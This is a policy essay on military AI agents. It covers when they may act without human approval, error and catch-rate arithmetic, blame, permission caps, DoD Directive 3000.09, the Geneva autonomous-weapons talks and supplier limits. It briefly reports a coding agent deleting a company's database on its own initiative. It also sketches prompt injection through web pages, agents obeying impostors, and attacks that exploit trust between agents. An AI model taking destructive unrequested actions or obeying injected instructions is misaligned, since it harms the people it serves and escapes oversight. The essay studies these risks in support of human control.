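Letting a system act removes the approver who could reject its bad suggestions, and lets it take steps that nobody has considered. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix an unrelated problem. An AI adviser could have suggested the same deletion, but its user would probably have noticed before agreeing. This protection depends on the user reading each step, because someone who approves only "fix the problem" has not considered whether to delete the database.

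An AI that acts also changes the evidence it will see next. Suppose one vehicle an hour drives through each of two valleys. An agent with a single drone watches the northern valley for eight hours and the southern one for two, so it sees eight vehicles in the north and two in the south. If it compares only the totals, it will conclude that the north is four times as busy and keep the drone there. The next day's pictures will seem to confirm this. An officer who always followed an AI adviser's suggestions would get the same result, but an officer who sometimes sent the drone south for another reason might discover the mistake. Engineers could prevent the mistake by having the agent compare vehicles seen per hour of watching.

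Armed forces may want agents to act in the situations where these dangers are hardest to control. ARI considers lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, because a drone that needs constant instructions is useless when an enemy jams its radio link. But nobody can call back an autonomous drone that has lost its link. ARI argues that the cases for and against autonomous attack rest on the same facts. This is persuasive for armed drones, but a drone that only takes pictures could keep working without a link at much lower risk.

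*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sorts the risks of agents into two groups. Amplified risks exist in earlier AI too, but agents make them worse. These risks include invented facts, opaque reasoning, misalignment, and the need for access to sensitive systems. Agent-specific risks include new methods of attack, forged identities, poor coordination between agents, and behaviour that appears only when several agents interact.

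These groups separate agents from earlier AI, rather than AI that acts from AI that advises. Agents that only advise can have risks from both groups, as the invented examples below show.

| Risk | Group | If the agent only advises | If the agent also acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Amplified | An officer reads about a convoy that doesn't exist | A drone leaves its post to look for the convoy |
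| Access to sensitive systems | Amplified | The agent reveals a secret in a report | The agent sends the secret to an outsider |
| Hidden instructions on a web page | Agent-specific | The agent reports a false position | The agent downloads malware |
| Forged identity | Agent-specific | The agent believes an impostor's report | The agent obeys an impostor's order |
| Poor coordination | Agent-specific | Two plans use the same bridge | Two convoys arrive at the bridge together |

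The risk in every row gets worse in the last column, but by different amounts. Revealing a secret may do serious harm even if the agent can't send messages, whereas two conflicting plans do little harm until somebody carries them out. An armed force could reduce some of the added risk by limiting what agents can reach or by monitoring them, but Rickli and Knappe point out that this also reduces the benefit of autonomy.

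The evidence for these risks is uneven. Rickli and Knappe cite an experiment in which exploiting the trust between agents let attackers compromise every multi-agent system tested. This is good evidence of a weakness that armed forces would need to fix. They also cite a study of more than 200 uses, in which 80% of multi-agent projects failed because of complexity and coordination problems. This is weaker evidence of danger, because a project that fails before deployment may only waste money.

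### When acting lowers risk

The best military example of software that lowers risk by acting is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who fainted during a hard turn in an F-16. Within seconds, the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to less than 4,400 feet. The instructor radioed the student to recover, which was correct advice, but the student was unconscious and couldn't follow it. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet upright and climbed.

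The system compares the jet's expected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot, takes control if the pilot does nothing, and hands control back once the jet is safe. Systems that only warn the pilot have also saved many lives, but they fail when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unable to fly, as the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) therefore argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that cutting accidents much further would require systems that take control.

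The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Shapiro reports that it made 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure. If those trials were independent, the failure rate is below about 0.18% with 95% confidence.

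Auto GCAS has several advantages that a targeting agent would lack. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the software doesn't have to interpret anyone's intent. Mountains don't move, and no one disguises them. The software takes over only at the last moment, and a needless climb usually does little harm. Its designers also ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. Even a modest extension to prevent mid-air collisions requires knowing where other jets are, which a terrain map can't show. A related system that prevents both kinds of collision performed well in a 2017 flight-test programme, but AFRL later said that the jets lacked a suitable secure data link for sharing their positions.

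Michael Santoro, a management professor, extends the case to targeting in Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van. Many white vans are harmless, so soldiers must judge each one from its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide soldiers, engineers can put them into software. If a situation is too unusual for the software, a stressed soldier may do no better. On this view, commanders should decide in advance how to balance missing a real threat against harming civilians. Operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing.

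It makes sense to set that balance before a battle. Comparing the soldier with the software is less convincing, because Santoro assumes that the soldier has no more information than the system. A soldier might recognise the driver, ask a local police officer, or wait to see who gets out. Santoro also gives no data on how often soldiers and software misjudge vans. The argument is strongest where people have neither extra information nor time to use it, as with the unconscious student.

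### Combining the positions in one calculation

Much of this dispute depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors people catch, and how much the software does. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 cases with a 2% error rate.

| Arrangement | Cases | Share wrong | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver who catches 70% | 1,000 | 2% | 6 |
| Approver who catches 10% | 1,000 | 2% | 18 |
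| No approver | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| No approver, three times the volume | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| No approver, better agent | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Better agent and an approver who catches 70% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| No approver, better agent, three times the volume | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 |

If the approver catches 10% of the original system's 20 errors, removing the approver adds only two errors, so most of the risk was already there. If the approver catches 70%, removing the approver adds 14, and acting clearly adds risk. Without an approver, the better agent makes five errors, one fewer than the original system with the 70% approver. But this comparison changes both the software and the approval step. Keeping the 70% approver with the better agent would cut the errors to an average of 1.5, unless the approver becomes less careful as errors become rarer. A better agent is therefore not in itself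 a reason to remove approval.

An agent that acts alone makes fewer errors than the old arrangement if:

k × a < e × (1 − c)

Here a is the acting agent's error rate, k is the ratio of its volume to the previous volume, e is the old system's error rate, and c is the share of errors the approver catches. With the good approver and unchanged volume, the agent must be wrong less than 0.6% of the time. If it handles three times as many cases, the limit falls to 0.2%. With the approver who catches 10% of errors, the limit is 1.8% at unchanged volume and 0.6% at triple the volume.

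Such small differences are hard to establish. Showing that an agent's error rate is below 0.6% takes 498 independent trials without a failure, and an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only about an 8% chance of passing them all. A headquarters could run a longer test that allows some failures, but an advantage of one error in 1,000 cases is a weak basis for removing an approver.

Tripling the number of actions also triples the number of correct ones, so 60 errors are not necessarily worse than 20. If the extra actions are fuel deliveries that units badly need, the error rate may be the better measure. If they are strikes, each wrong one can kill people, and a commander should be able to justify the total number of errors.

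Counting errors leaves out the harm from refusing or delaying correct actions. In the earlier example, the good approver also rejected 49 correct recommendations. Removing the approver prevents those losses but adds 14 errors. Ignoring delay, this reduces total harm if rejecting a correct action does more than about 29% as much harm as taking a wrong one. That may be true for urgent warnings, but it is unlikely for most strikes. If Auto GCAS had to wait for an unconscious pilot to respond, both the pilot and the jet would be lost.

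The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an unapproved error does twice as much harm because it spreads before anyone notices it, the 0.6% limit falls to 0.3%. A person can also introduce errors, such as by miscopying a coordinate, and removing that person would prevent those errors.

Armed forces can limit an agent's volume, and they can often estimate the harm from a particular wrong action. Much less is known about the other quantities:

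- **Catch rates and wrongful refusals.** The civilian experiments are only a rough guide to how well officers would check a military agent's actions in war, or how their checking would change after months of use.
- **Field error rates.** Clean tests say little about an agent whose memory, tools or enemy has since changed.
- **The cost of waiting.** It is obvious for a falling jet, but few headquarters have published what they lose while an order waits.

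These gaps also mean that nobody can say for all military agents whether acting adds risk or only moves it. A unit could still find out for a single task, such as rerouting its own trucks, by testing its approvers and its agent on the same cases.

### Who takes the blame

Who is responsible for errors is a separate question from how many occur. An approver who catches only two of 20 errors does little to protect anyone, but an inquiry can name that approver as responsible for the other 18.

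*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and does not argue that it is unsafe.

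One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automatic system handed more control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing the stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

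The pilots did make serious mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but it is unfair to treat those mistakes as almost the whole explanation. Something similar happened in 2018, when a Volvo driven by Uber's software killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software misrecognised the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while the software drove. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, soon faced possible criminal charges. The driver may have been watching a video, but research had long shown that people are bad at suddenly taking over from automation. Santoro's proposal has the same problem, because it relies on operators to monitor a system and step in when it fails.

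A military approver could end up in the same position. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. This would make it harder for everyone to avoid responsibility, but it would be unfair to a lieutenant who has 86 seconds per target and no access to the original intelligence. Naming the lieutenant is fair only if he or she has enough time, separate evidence and the power to refuse.

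Removing the lieutenant doesn't settle who is responsible either. An inquiry might focus on the commander who allowed the agent to act and the officials who bought it, which could be fairer because they made the larger choices. Or they might blame one another. Santoro proposes using the distinctions military law already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, so that an engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more blame than one who followed sound procedures. This is sensible, but Davidovic warns that a language model's opacity could make it hard to establish which choices led to a bad strike.

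Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after a software fault, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A military inquiry would be more likely to blame the right people if the software recorded exactly what each approver saw, how long they had, and what they could have refused.

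## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

A headquarters has to decide which specific actions an agent may take before anyone has reviewed them, such as moving a particular drone, disconnecting a particular laptop or sending an order to a particular platoon. It can decide differently for each one, so it doesn't have to settle whether the agent should be autonomous in general.

### Four settings

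Whether an agent may take an action without approval can depend on how much harm a mistake would do, whether people could undo it, and how long they can delay the action before the delay does more harm than a mistake would.

| Harm from a mistake | Can people undo it? | How long can the action wait? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Yes | Any time | Act freely |
| Moderate | Mostly | Seconds | Act and report |
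| Moderate | At some cost | Minutes | Act unless vetoed |
| Moderate | At some cost | Hours | Wait for approval |
| Grave | No | Minutes or longer | Wait for approval |
| Grave | No | Seconds | Act within a narrow class that a commander approved in advance |

An agent that acts freely just keeps a log, and someone later audits a sample of it. An agent that acts and reports also tells a named person immediately, so people can detect problems sooner. An agent subject to a veto announces what it is about to do, then waits a set time so that a person can stop it.

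A mistake is grave if it could kill someone, leave troops open to attack or lead another state to respond. The staff should judge how grave a mistake is by its worst plausible result in the circumstances. The last row of the table is an exception for threats such as an incoming missile.

The veto setting is the easiest to misuse, because the agent acts when the countdown ends even if nobody is watching. A headquarters could let the countdown run only while an officer is signed in to watch. Orders would then wait whenever nobody was free, which is inconvenient but would make the staff shortage visible.

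### Limits and the power to halt

The setting determines who looks at an action and when. It doesn't determine how many actions can go wrong first, so each permission also needs limits on rate, area and duration. A cap on the total number of actions is useful too:

largest possible harm = harm per wrong action × the smaller of (rate × duration) and the total cap

If the truck-routing agent may send five routes a minute for two hours, it could still send 600 wrong routes, as many as it sent in 15 minutes without a limit. If its permission also ends after 60 routes, and each wrong route wastes two hours, it can waste at most 120 hours of driving before a person renews the permission.

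This ceiling holds even if the agent is wrong far more often than its tests suggested. That is a considerable advantage because error rates and catch rates are hard to measure, whereas a cap is a chosen number. But software that the agent can't change must check each action against the rules before the agent takes it, and all copies of the agent must share one cap.

Each permission should also name a person on every shift who can halt the agent without asking anyone. Halting the agent should be easier than loosening its limits. If any officer on duty can stop it but only the commander who signed the permission can widen it, a tired night shift can't let the agent act unless someone objects in time when it is supposed to wait for approval. Some halts will be needless, and people will have to do the agent's work themselves during them.

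### Five permissions and what they cost

The limits below are invented, and a real unit would set them from its own trials.

| Action | Setting | Limits | Who can halt the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a camera drone to look at a farm | Act and report | One move per drone every ten minutes, inside the brigade's area, for one shift | Intelligence officer |
| Isolating a laptop that may be infected | Act and report | Ten an hour, from a list that excludes servers, for one week | Network analyst |
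| Ordering supply trucks onto a new route | Act unless vetoed within five minutes | 60 routes, on roads behind the front, for two hours | Logistics officer |
| Striking a building | Wait for approval | One building per approval, which lapses after 24 hours | Commander, or the operator following the missile |
| Firing at a missile approaching a ship | Approved in advance as a class | Four interceptors, in one sector, for 30 minutes | Officer of the watch |

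The agent should ask before moving a drone that is the only one watching a place on the commander's list, such as a bridge. The ten-minute limit between moves means the agent will lose some vehicles it could have followed, because a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in that time.

If an enemy set off 2,000 false alarms in an eight-hour night, the cap on isolating laptops would keep the agent from disconnecting more than 80. But in a real attack on 30 laptops at once, the cap would leave 20 connected. If the intruder could take over another computer from each of those every five minutes, each could lead to 12 more within an hour. The agent should call the analyst as soon as it reaches the cap, and the analyst should be able to raise the cap.

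For the trucks, a five-minute countdown could be too long. A convoy driving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel more than three kilometres in that time, perhaps past the culvert where the ambush is. The agent could split the order, telling the convoy to stop at once, which is easy to reverse, and sending the new route when the countdown ends. A stationary convoy may be an easy target, though, so the commander might allow immediate stops only on certain stretches of road. An order that moves the screening company before an attack should wait for approval, as the strike does.

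Approving strikes takes a lot of staff time. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 buildings takes 500 hours, or about 21 reviewers working around the clock for a day. If 200 of the strikes are delayed by more than a day, their approvals lapse and checking them again takes another 100 hours. A force can usually spare this time for buildings, but mobile launchers may leave before a strike is approved. If approval takes five minutes and 15 out of 100 launchers drive away in that time, the force misses those 15 and faces whatever they go on to fire. A commander could reduce this loss by assigning one well-informed officer solely to check launchers. Approval is worth the staff time and missed targets only if the reviewers have evidence the agent didn't select.

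On the ship, each limit protects friendly aircraft but also gives the enemy an opening. If six missiles arrive together, the agent stops after firing four interceptors unless the officer lifts the limit in time. Firing at a missile from outside the sector requires manual approval, which may come too late. The 30-minute limit makes the crew check regularly whether a friendly aircraft has entered the sector, but if they forget to renew the permission, they lose their automatic defence. A captain who expects a large attack might reasonably accept looser limits, but would then need to warn friendly pilots to stay away.

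### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule on autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only some of these actions because it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless a specific exemption applies, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. When the department released the directive, an official stressed that it bans no particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

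Of the five actions, the directive would apply to the ship's interceptors and to the missile that hits the building. It doesn't cover the camera drone, the laptops, the truck routes or the software that proposed the building as a target. These omissions are understandable in a policy on weapons, but they mean that a unit could let an agent do most of its work unsupervised without triggering the directive's review.

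According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December.

The update's effect may depend on whether it treats software as part of a weapon. CSIS favours treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Just Security would keep the directive and tighten its terms, because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare". The broader definition could have the advantage of covering an agent that edits the target list. But it could also require officials to review every new version of much ordinary software, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. Reviewing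 only software that can change a target or send an order would be easier to sustain.

Congress could also set rules. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's vote does not make them law.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

International negotiators have drafted limits that closely resemble those in the permission table, but only for weapons. They work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) recorded its provisional agreement of 18 December 2025 in its *Rolling text* (2025).

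The text would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, it says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". States should ensure this partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. These measures are sound, but the text uses "should", which is weaker than "must".

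Under the GGE on LAWS text, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the target's parameters in advance, so the ship's automatic mode would count. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair added this clause because some feared the definition would otherwise cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control. It also objected that negotiators had deleted a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A July 2026 draft restored similar wording, which the Red Cross supported in a working paper that names the same four qualities (ICRC, 2026).

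The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. It defines an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. This is looser than the December text, which required the combination to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover parts of a network that only might contribute to an attack, and that those parts might then need legal review. An agent that feeds targets to an autonomous weapon could be one of them. The chair said the change did not alter the meaning, so negotiators may well disagree about this later.

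States still disagreed widely despite the consensus. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye stated that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

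The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without starting those negotiations. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but any party can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal talks all week and that the United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

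Even a strong treaty of this kind would not cover most agents. It would clearly cover the ship's automatic mode, but it would cover the strike software only if that software could also fire without approval. It would not cover the laptops or the trucks.

The REAIM summits, a separate series, deal with military AI of all kinds, so they cover the agents that the Geneva text misses. Spain hosted the third on 4–5 February 2026. According to SIPRI, it included a panel on agentic AI, at which Vincent Boulanin discussed whether agents pose fundamentally new dangers to international security. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Those two are among the countries most likely to build military agents.

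### Whether one rule could replace the table

Some people would prefer a simpler rule than a table of permissions. In 2025 Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, called for a ban on using generative AI, including language models, to control weapons in any way. The main reason is that these models sometimes produce false output without warning, which is intolerable when one mistake can kill someone.

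A ban of this kind is easy to state, and a buyer could write it into a contract without defining "autonomous". It would still permit agents to steer camera drones and isolate laptops. But a ban on "control" might not cover a language model that picks a building and leaves ordinary software to guide the missile there, even though the model has made the important choice. The ban would also not prevent errors by older software, such as the Patriot system's classification of a British jet as a missile. And since the argument for the ban rests on reliability, supporters would have to say what test results, if any, would justify lifting it. Showing a failure rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, so the ban could be sensible for years even if models keep improving.

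The Geneva phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" can fit both a ship under attack and a planned strike on a factory, because it allows less supervision when there is less time. But if each state decides for itself what the context requires, as Russia wants, the phrase rules out very little. A force could make the phrase more specific by publishing the level of human supervision it uses for each class of action, though it might want to keep the exact limits secret from an enemy.

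Others argue that forces with strict approval rules will lose to faster opponents. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying Western press reports, a revision of US targeting doctrine states that humans initiate actions under current rules, but that the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the subject, and its account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Hegseth's view that "speed wins".

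The argument that requiring approval gives the enemy an advantage holds for the ship and for fast intruders, and the permission table already lets agents act in those cases without approval for each action. It does not hold for a building that will still be standing tomorrow. Mobile launchers and similar targets fall between these cases. An enemy that requires no approval could gain a real advantage in striking them, but it would also fire at more false targets, which wastes missiles and could kill its own troops. A force could measure the effects of its own approval rule by recording how many targets escaped while an officer was checking them, and how many of the strikes the officer refused would have been mistakes.

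### When the supplier sets the limit

A company that supplies a model can also restrict what an agent may do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was the first major test of this. According to Grantland and colleagues, the US military had used the company's model Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader, although details remain unconfirmed. Anthropic's terms prohibited violent uses, and the Pentagon began reviewing the partnership.

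In late February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

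Both sides had a reasonable argument. A supplier knows its model's failures better than most buyers do, and may be the only party able to see that a planned use exceeds the model's abilities. But nobody elected the supplier, and it may not know how the military uses its model in secret operations. A commander would also take a serious risk by relying on software that a company might withdraw during a war.

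Anthropic's limit on weapons was also narrow, covering only systems that select and attack targets without a person. It would not have prevented Maven from proposing targets in Iran for people to approve. Sputnik, again citing other media, says that Maven was using Claude at the time. The limit also would not have stopped an agent from moving drones or sending orders to trucks. A military that dislikes one company's terms can look for another supplier.

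These disagreements are easier to settle before a military depends on the product. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a SIPRI briefing at the Geneva talks in March identified procurement as the stage at which armed forces specify how people and machines will work together. A contract could list the actions an agent may take under each setting, who may change the list, and how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing the model. The Pentagon could refuse terms it found too strict while it still had time to buy something else.
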